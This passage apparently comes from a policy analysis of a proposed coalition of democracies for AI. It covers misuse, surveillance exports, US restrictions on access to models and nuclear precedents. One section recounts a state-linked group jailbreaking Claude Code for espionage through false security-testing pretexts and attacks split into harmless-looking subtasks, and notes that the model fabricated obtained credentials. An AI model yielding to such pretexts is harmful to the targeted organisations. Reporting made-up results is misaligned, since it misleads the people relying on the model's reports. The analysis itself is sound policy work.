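The coalition's own companies could also shorten the head start. If one of them published a comparable model with poor safeguards after a month, an 18-month lead over China would not help the hospitals.

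### When a coalition's models serve its adversaries

An adversary that can open an account with an AI company doesn't need to build or steal a model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company named GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for espionage. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

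Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work. In one example, it spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and breaking in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. It also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

The group got past Claude's safeguards by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. These American safeguards had much the same weakness that CAISI later found in GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious requests but helped when nobody mentioned a bad purpose. An 8% compliance rate in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a model would respond to an attacker with a cover story.

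No chip control or lead over China would have helped the coalition prevent these attacks, because the group used an American model on an American company's service. The targets probably included some organisations in friendly countries.

But Anthropic did notice the hackers, and over ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It could do this only because the hackers had to use its service. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If those hackers ran their own copies of the model, DeepSeek could not have seen or stopped them.

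Closed models therefore give companies in a coalition a chance to catch and stop misuse after their safeguards fail. How often they do so is uncertain, because the public knows only about the abuse that companies catch and choose to report. A September 2026 report by Anthropic covered more than 30 further groups or campaigns. According to CBS News, the company also banned people it found had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

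### Preparing instead of locking down

In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should treat any head start as time to prepare. She was responding to a proposal, co-written by Eric Schmidt, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, locking down model weights and adding safeguards. She accepts that terrorists might use advanced AI to kill a great many people, but argues that these measures would stop working.

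She reasons that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while training a model with any given ability gets cheaper. If that second cost falls fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years and less than $100,000 in five. A government can watch the few companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would need far more intrusive powers to watch everyone who can spend $100,000, and it would still miss people.

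Nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model for controlling AI, differ from AI because their ingredients have stayed scarce. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in anyone's garden. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar point and adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though uranium made them at least somewhat enforceable. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also rejects the comparison.

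Toner calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power companies and hospitals improve their security, build the new abilities into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. She would lengthen the buffer with limited delays before anyone publishes a powerful model, and with better forecasts that let preparation start before the ability exists.

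Glasswing fits this description well, although Toner wrote a year before it started. Events in the summer of 2026 also support her view that restriction gains only limited time. But her argument is compatible with a coalition that has a lead. She thinks export controls could limit how many developers can train frontier models, and a longer lead would lengthen the buffer. She would object to a coalition that treated the lead as the solution and neglected the repairs.

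She also admits her approach might fail. AI could improve so fast that several new dangers arrive together, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She doesn't expect preparation to work nearly as well against loss of control, because people have far less experience with that danger.

### Why biology may be harder

The strongest reply to Toner is that preparation works much better against software attacks than against disease. A defender can use Mythos Preview to find a program's flaws before an attacker does, then send a fix to a billion devices overnight. Nobody can scan the human body for every weakness and update it. A new pathogen spreads by itself, while a vaccine takes months to develop and has to reach people one at a time. If biology favours the attacker, even a brief period of wide access could be disastrous,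 and a government might reasonably try to restrict access to the relevant abilities for as long as possible, even if doing so has serious drawbacks.

Attackers still have to make a real pathogen, which requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can control some of these regardless of what AI can do. Toner's suggestions include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens.

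Within 18 months, determined governments could probably buy masks and require DNA suppliers to check their customers, but scientists have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades. A coalition would therefore have good reason to restrict both the abilities and the materials needed for biological weapons, and to start preparing well before a model reaches the dangerous level.

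## Would democratic leadership limit the spread of AI for repression?

The coalition's supporters argue that if democracies lead in AI and refuse to sell tools of repression, autocrats will find those tools harder to get. This would address governments' misuse of AI against their own people, which defenses against hackers, such as AI companies banning accounts and hospitals patching software, do little to prevent.

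Democratic leadership would limit the spread of AI for repression only if Chinese companies are an important source of the tools now and companies in democracies would turn away the customers that Chinese companies accept. Fairly good evidence supports the first condition, at least for facial recognition. But companies in democracies have often sold to repressive governments too.

### Replacing the people who carry out orders

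Repression takes many people, and some of them may refuse to carry it out. Amodei argued in January 2026 that this constrains today's autocracies, because there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. In October 1989, for example, East German security forces let about 70,000 protesters march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A leader with an army of autonomous drones wouldn't have needed those forces to cooperate.

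AI could replace the people who carry out surveillance as well as those who use force. If the residents of a city of 10 million averaged 20 minutes of phone calls a day, the police would need more than 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts to listen to everything. A small staff could use software to transcribe and sort the same calls. Amodei thinks a powerful enough system could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so.

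*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbots can classify text, work out who is connected to whom and write code, all abilities that state surveillance systems already use. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, for example, reportedly links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and constantly checks for behaviour that the authorities consider a sign of instability. Officials sometimes act on its results despite uncertainty.

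AI will probably replace the people who carry out surveillance well before it replaces police officers, who still have to make the arrests. But as a government comes to depend on fewer people, it depends more on whoever supplies its software. A supplier could refuse to sell the software. A supplier that runs it in its own data centre could also cut the government off later, which is much harder with cameras and servers that the police already own.

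### Who sells surveillance AI

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) was the first broad count. It found that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries, while Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14.

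Feldstein recorded whether a country had AI surveillance technology, but did not judge whether the country used it lawfully. Advanced democracies were more likely to have the technology than closed autocracies (51% compared with 37%), so having it is a poor measure of repression. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* argued that AI cameras were far more widely available than Feldstein had found.

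In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues used Feldstein's sources to build a more detailed dataset. They searched the websites and press coverage of the companies he had identified, then added other companies from a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries exported to 136. China had the most deals, with 250, followed closely by the United States, with 215.

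China exports a lot of most things, so the number of deals doesn't show that it specialises in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared these deals with trade in 16 product categories linked to other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. They looked at whether each pair of countries traded in each category at all. China was about 47 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to a given country than expected from its other advanced exports and from other countries' exports.

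They then divided the importing countries by Polity score, a standard measure of how democratic a government is, and counted those scoring at least 7 out of 10 as mature democracies. The next table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies. The figures for other exporters are the totals minus China and the United States.

| Importing countries | From China | From the United States | From other countries | Total |
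|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Beraja and colleagues estimated that, compared with China's other advanced exports, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate adjusts for the size of each economy and its distance from China, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. They found no such bias in American exports or in any of China's other advanced exports.

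This supports Amodei's concern about China, but the table also shows that China accounted for only about a quarter of deals with autocracies and weak democracies. The United States accounted for about a tenth, and other countries, many of them probably democracies, made the rest. Germany, for instance, had the second-most exports of "smart city" systems, which connect cameras and other sensors across a city. A coalition could therefore affect a lot of this trade by restricting its own members, whatever China did.

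### Unrest, elections and cause

Beraja and colleagues also checked when governments bought the systems. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large increase in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of about 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year. They found no similar increase in the two years before the unrest or the two years after. They also found none for mature democracies, American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese products. Imports of Chinese weapons, however, followed a similar pattern.

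The timing of purchases suggests that some governments buy Chinese surveillance AI to control their opponents. It is harder to show that the purchases achieve this. Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more from China during unrest. But the decline was about as large when they bought from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten its control may lead to both the purchases and the worse elections.

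They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that had bought the most from China during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had bought less. A gap that large in this direction would appear by chance about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence that the technology keeps autocrats in power. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic states as fact that China's exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent and entrench their rule. The trade data are consistent with that claim but don't prove it.

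The data are also limited because they come mostly from deals that companies announced, and American companies may be more reluctant to advertise sales to autocrats. Beraja and colleagues got similar results for China when they left American exports out of the comparison. Leaks can reveal some of what companies don't announce. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

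The trade data also end in 2021, before chatbots became common. Facial recognition doesn't need a frontier model, so even a two-year lead in the best models might have little effect on this trade. A lead would matter more for the kind of system Amodei fears, which could read everyone's messages and judge their loyalty.

More recent figures suggest that China's position in Africa is still strong. A March 2026 report from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on surveillance of public spaces. Nigeria alone had spent over $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Nyabiage reported that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries. CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026), an interview with one of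 the report's editors, notes that sellers promote the systems as a way to reduce crime.

Chinese loans help explain these sales. Semafor reports that governments typically pay for the systems with soft loans, which have easier terms than commercial loans. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* adds that Chinese state banks often require borrowers to use Chinese suppliers. However, Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Loans may influence which company gets a contract more than whether a government wants the systems.

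China also exports the skills to use such systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted nearly 900 training programmes that China gave foreign police and other security forces between 2000 and 2025, in at least 138 countries. Export controls on chips wouldn't affect these programmes.

### What companies in democracies sell

Spyware is the clearest example of democracies supplying repression. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can take over a phone and read its messages. In 2016, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to install it on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. The evidence pointed to the Emirati government, which later imprisoned him. NSO cannot export its products without approval from Israel's defence ministry.

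European governments have approved similar sales. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed exports of Predator, a rival to Pegasus, to Madagascar. Greece and Israel now both belong to Pax Silica.

American technology has helped build China's surveillance system. Haver found in *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* that Chinese police regularly acquire and use American companies' products. An Associated Press investigation found that both Republican and Democratic administrations had helped American companies sell servers, cloud services, biometric systems and other technology that Chinese police use to monitor citizens. Some of this technology, such as servers, also has ordinary commercial uses like banking. Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network, report shows* explains that early American restrictions, imposed after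 the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, were narrow.

American chatbots may also help spread AI for repression. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* cites a case OpenAI called Peer Review as evidence that people close to a state could use a general-purpose model to help develop surveillance tools. OpenAI can close these users' accounts, but only if it notices that an ordinary-looking programming request is for a surveillance tool.

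Export rules based on human rights have had mixed results. In October 2019, the United States put Hikvision, SenseTime and several other Chinese companies on its Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. The listing didn't stop them from selling cameras to other countries. The United States added NSO to the same list in 2021, which hurt the company's business, but American investors bought control of it in 2025 and its Pegasus spyware survived.

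Three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' dataset had published their own policies restricting these sales. IBM's policy depended on the type of government, Microsoft's applied to police departments, and Google's applied to all governments.

### Whether refused buyers go elsewhere

The usual defence of such sales is that a customer who can't buy from a democracy will buy from China. The history of armed drone sales somewhat supports this argument. The United States refused for years to sell armed drones to several Gulf states, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia bought Chinese ones instead. Washington loosened its rules in 2020, partly to win customers back.

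For surveillance AI, there is less evidence of a switch. Microsoft introduced the first of the three bans in 2018. When Beraja and colleagues looked only at earlier deals, China's exports already leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, although somewhat less than over the full period and with more uncertainty. American exports leaned towards mature democracies before the bans, but not visibly over the full period. The bans therefore don't explain China's popularity with autocrats. But only three companies adopted them, so these figures can't show what would happen if all democracies refused together.

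Based on the table of average deals, if every exporter except China refused to sell to autocracies and weak democracies, they would give up 6.3 of the 8.5 deals that such a country made on average. If half of those purchases went to China instead, the country's total would fall by 37%. If 90% did, it would fall by only about 7%. These rough estimates are generous because they assume that every exporter except China would take part and that every sale to these countries supports repression.

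The effect of refusing to sell AI to repressive governments would probably vary by product. Many Chinese companies make good surveillance cameras, so a government that was refused cameras could easily buy them elsewhere. A frontier model, or a service that needs thousands of advanced chips, would be harder to replace as long as the coalition kept its lead. Refusal is therefore more likely to work against future systems than against those governments have been buying for the past decade.

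A coalition can also win customers over with a better offer. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company that had promised under American pressure to remove Chinese equipment. The deal weakened China's position in the Emirates but did not make the Emirati government less repressive.

### Members that are not democracies

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two monarchies without competitive national elections, signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration without accepting the rule against repression that Amodei wants. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, has classed two other signatories, India and Singapore, as electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. India's government rejects this assessment. By V-Dem's measure, four of the declaration's ten signatories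 would not qualify for a coalition of democracies.

The United Arab Emirates shows why it is hard to exclude undemocratic countries. In 2025, it agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The National. Amodei warns that a government without democratic limits could seize a data centre on its territory and use the AI inside for its own purposes. He considers this less dangerous than China's position because running a frontier model doesn't enable a country to build the next one. However, running an existing model could still be enough for a government to repress its population.

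There is still a case for admitting the Emirates. Its government has the money to buy chips elsewhere, and inspectors would have a better chance of getting into a data centre inside the coalition than one built by China. American companies could also withdraw support if the government abused their technology. But these advantages depend on the coalition setting conditions, and it has the most influence before it delivers the chips.

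Amodei describes the safeguards members would need mainly in terms of American law. A general promise to respect human rights would be easy to sign and hard to test, and Feldstein found that governments deliberately hide what they can do. A useful condition would turn the promise into things that an outsider could check. It might look like this:

| What a member would promise | What inspectors would check |
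|---|---|
| Not to use AI to monitor the whole population | A public list of surveillance contracts, and which databases each system can search |
| To get a court order before searching private messages | A sample of search logs, compared with court records |
| Not to buy personal data in bulk | Security agencies' payments to data brokers |
| Not to use fully autonomous weapons at home | Police and military equipment, including who can switch it off |
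| Not to sell these tools to governments that break the rules | Export licences, refusals and later resales |

The first of these rules would need a precise definition, because a city that uses cameras to find stolen cars collects much of the same information as one that uses them to follow protesters. The inspectors would have to check who can search the records, for what reason and for how long. Because search logs can be incomplete, they would also need to interview lawyers and activists without government officials present.

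The coalition would also need a penalty. It could deliver chips in stages and stop if a member refused an inspection. The United States could start doing this on its own if it ended its presumption of approval for chip licences to the Emirates. A fixed rule for stopping deliveries would work better than a vote each time, because members that wanted Emirati money or energy would have a reason to overlook abuses.

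Even strict inspections would miss some repressive uses of AI. A government could run facial recognition on a few servers in a police station, far from any large data centre, or use a Chinese model it had downloaded. The condition would do more to keep the coalition's own technology from being used for repression than to end repression in member countries.

Democracies would have to accept the same inspections, which may be the hardest part to negotiate. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* cites reports that Israel has used facial recognition in Gaza to identify people at checkpoints and in drone footage. If inspectors could examine the United Arab Emirates but not Israel or the United States, the Emirates would have good reason to call the rule hypocritical.

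### Repression inside the democracies

A coalition built around the United States depends on American democracy staying healthy. In its annual report of March 2026, V-Dem downgraded the country from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy. Such countries still hold reasonably free elections, but they have weaker limits on what leaders can do between them. Amodei relies on those limits when he argues that democracies are safer holders of powerful AI.

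Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models, which it already used for classified work. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use its suppliers' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they did not plan to use Claude for either, but that a private company should not decide what the armed forces could lawfully do.

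On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while that case continued.

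The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company could refuse work that a democracy needs for its defence. But limiting AI to lawful uses protects people only as well as the law does. Amodei had argued a month earlier that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. In the past, the government would have had trouble sorting through so many recordings, but AI removes that obstacle without any change in the law.

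The dispute also showed that one supplier can do little on its own. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but the Pentagon still had access to a frontier model. When an American company refuses, a foreign autocrat can turn to China, and the American government can turn to another American company. A rule that applied to every supplier would be much harder for either to avoid.

Amodei wants governments to use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Autonomous weapons are a difficult case, because democracies may need them against an invader. His main fear is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Human soldiers can refuse an order, and the outside oversight he proposes would restore some of that protection if the courts and officers in charge of it are independent of the leader they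 are meant to restrain.

Most of his safeguards would need new laws. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict agencies' purchases of personal data, but the Senate never voted on it. That problem existed well before powerful AI, so it is doubtful that Congress will act quickly on the newer problems AI creates.

The coalition could also create a loophole in its rule on repression. Amodei wants members to share intelligence they collect using AI. If the law stopped the United States from monitoring its own citizens, another member could monitor them and pass on the results. Each government could then say it had kept its promise not to spy on its own people. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover information a member receives from its partners as well as information it collects itself.

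## What happens to the countries left outside?

Most countries would start outside the coalition. Amodei's plan offers them a share of AI's benefits if they support it, and a chance to join later. Critics expect outsiders to wait for technology that others already have, turn to China for it, or live with rules they had no part in writing. US restrictions on chips and models in 2025 and 2026 already provide some evidence about access, and they affected close allies too.

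### Three tiers of chip buyers

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set a worldwide licensing requirement for certain advanced chips and model weights, with a buyer's chances of approval depending on its location. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes three tiers: 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones (most notably China), and a middle tier of all other countries.

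Most middle-tier countries would have had a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, plus separate allowances for small orders and approved companies. Amodei thought DeepSeek alone had about that many chips. The middle tier included countries the United States usually treats as friends, such as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. It also included India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are half of the governments that later signed the San Francisco Declaration.

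The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement rule and issued guidance in the meantime. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, this included a warning to people everywhere that using advanced Chinese chips could violate American export controls because of how Chinese companies had designed or made them. The US government was therefore telling other countries to avoid Huawei's chips without promising them enough Nvidia chips.

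Since then, access has depended more on individual deals. The Emirates negotiated a huge AI campus, for instance, while the November 2026 rule listed Singapore and four other countries as diversion risks. Fewer countries face limits now than under the tiers, but the published tiers at least let governments know which limits applied to them. Negotiation favours governments with money, energy or something else Washington wants, and the poorest countries have the least to offer.

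### Which governments got the restricted models

Access to models has been even less predictable. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it briefed senior American officials, and the National Security Agency got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The UK AI Security Institute could also test the model, but most of Europe could not. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model.

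On 2 June, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, to more organisations abroad. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, named 14 of the countries that gained access:

- India, Japan and South Korea
- Australia, Canada and New Zealand
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland

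NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access too. The Japanese government had been asking for access, and the finance minister said her country was "very grateful" (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). The list contains no country in Africa or Latin America, though it may be incomplete. Kenya, a founding member of the international network of testing institutes, is missing.

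Each organisation had to meet security requirements set by Anthropic, which estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising scarce access by the number of people at risk is sensible, because one fix at a large software supplier protects customers everywhere, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Even a power company that served all of Uruguay would serve only about 3.5 million people.

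Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government took over the decision and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company shut down both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from Americans.

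Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It replied that the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. The company had an obvious interest in getting its product back on sale. But if it was right about the flaws, the order stopped allies from using the model while denying attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

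The US government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model while the French government still needed a licence. The same day, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

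Britain had a similar experience on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Politico later reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back their next models until American officials had tested them. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Before that report, the lack of access had looked like Anthropic's choice, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

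Washington reversed the decision in October after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute has no legal right to test models, so it depends on companies volunteering them and on the White House not objecting.

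Most of the governments on the June list waited eight weeks for Mythos Preview, foreign users lost access to Mythos 5 for at least 18 days, and Britain's dispute over pre-release testing lasted about six weeks. If China is only four months behind, an eight-week wait takes up nearly half the time an allied government has to prepare before similar models become available elsewhere.

American officials had reasonable grounds for the policy. They wanted to secure their own systems before showing a powerful hacking model to anyone else, and every extra user is another possible leak. However, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, says that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, making British testers wait does little to prevent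 such theft, which is the bigger danger.

Supporters of the coalition can fairly object that the United States acted alone, and that a proper agreement might have prevented this by, for example, promising every member's testing institute access within two weeks of the American one. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants something similar. She said it was wrong to withhold Mythos from America's closest intelligence partners and called for a unified "Western stack" of AI tools, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. That would help Australia and Britain but do nothing for Uruguay.

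### Building their own or borrowing from China

A country that can't count on American AI could try to build its own. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the June order a "massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States wouldn't use its leverage, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Gomez is right about the leverage, though he has reason to encourage this view because he sells an alternative to American models.

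Several middle powers (countries with some technical and diplomatic weight, but far less than the United States or China) had started national AI projects well before the order. India chose Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national language model. South Korea picked five teams for a similar programme that August. Switzerland's public universities published Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in September. These governments wanted models that handled their own languages and laws and that nobody abroad could switch off. None of them was reacting to the loss of Mythos, so the projects aren't evidence that exclusion causes countries to build their own models.

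They are also far from the frontier. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 would have about 3 trillion parameters, more than 40 times as many as Apertus. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, but the difference gives some idea of the cost of competing. A national model the size of Apertus can be useful in a tax office but may not be much help against an attacker with a model like Mythos.

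Other middle powers are trying to make themselves harder to exclude. Australia has announced its own AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic is considering the country as a site for data centres to train AI models. David Wroe, who works on AI security at Good Ancestors, wants the United States to spread such infrastructure among trusted countries. Hosting data centres might give Australia some influence, since it could regulate or even seize them, but the United States could still block new chips from reaching them.

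Adopting Chinese open-weight models is far cheaper for a country than building its own. But the rise of nearly 1,000% in DeepSeek downloads that NIST found in 2025 is weak evidence that exclusion drives countries to adopt them. The figure covers downloads everywhere, including in countries with full access to American models, and the rise came before the United States had barred foreigners from any model. Chinese models are free to download and cheap to run, which is probably enough to explain most of their popularity. To show that exclusion matters, researchers would need to find that adoption rose faster in countries that lost access than in similar countries that kept it, and an 18-day ban was too short for that comparison.

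Chinese models limit how much the coalition can gain by excluding other countries. A government that can't get Claude can immediately download Kimi instead. This may lead to more misuse than selling that government a service that an American company could supervise.

The substitute may be getting worse, though. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and suggests Chinese models could now fall up to nine months behind. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, The Business Times reported. These forecasts come from unnamed insiders and a journalist's extrapolation, so they could easily be wrong.

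If the controls on China slow its AI development, they will also hold back every country that relies on Chinese models. A hospital in Nairobi that uses a free Chinese model to check its software would get the next version later, even though nobody had decided to restrict Kenya. Beijing's proposed ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure could have a similar effect. The allied democracies and China may both share less AI with outside countries at the same time.

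### What the nuclear record does and doesn't show

Both sides of this argument cite nuclear history, usually the case of Britain. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement. In 1946, the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the American government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952. The two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958.

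Exclusion alone doesn't explain the British bomb. Britain had announced its own atomic research establishment in 1945, before the McMahon Act, and many of its leaders thought a great power needed the weapon anyway. The Act probably made them more determined, and it reduced Washington's influence over what they built. It also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, the country Washington was most worried about, which tested one in 1949 with the help of spies, three years before Britain did.

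The risk of espionage is also a reason not to share secrets with allies. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union some of its most valuable information on the atomic bomb, had come to the American laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team. A coalition that shares secrets with more partners has to rely on their vetting as well as its own.

Atoms for Peace, the programme Amodei takes as a model, had mixed results too. It spread reactors, training and medical isotopes, and led to the IAEA, the agency whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It also spread know-how useful for bombs. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. It had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful explosion.

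Security guarantees did better with some allies, but a guarantee restrains an ally only as long as the ally believes it. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards a nuclear bomb in the 1970s and eventually stopped under heavy American pressure. Both depended on the United States for protection, which Washington could promise to continue or threaten to withdraw. France tested a bomb in 1960 despite NATO's protection, partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk an American city to save a French one.

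The nearest AI equivalent to the American nuclear guarantee would be a promise of reliable access and help against AI attacks. That promise would be harder to keep credible. Nobody has had to test the nuclear guarantee, but an ally that uses an American model finds out every working day whether it still has access, and the June order broke that kind of trust in one afternoon.

The comparison with nuclear technology is weaker still because model weights can be copied. India needed more plutonium for each additional bomb, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. A government with one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more and run as many as its chips allow. This makes sharing weights more dangerous than sharing reactors. However, a company can share a model's benefits without handing over the weights by letting other countries use it as a service, an option reactor suppliers didn't have.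 In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader gives the follower older discoveries in return for restraint. Access to a supervised service could be part of that kind of bargain, but the follower would have to believe that the access would continue.

### Ryan's objection

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026), a former United Nations official, makes the most direct criticism of the coalition from the outsiders' point of view. He welcomes Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but objects to the international half of the plan. In that half, Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons but leaves out what Ryan considers the main lesson, that rivals needed common institutions.

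His argument starts from the fact that the worst harms would cross borders. A pathogen designed with AI would infect people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Preventing this takes verification, a way to check that developers are following the rules. Inspectors need access wherever the danger is, but a coalition of allies can inspect only its own members.

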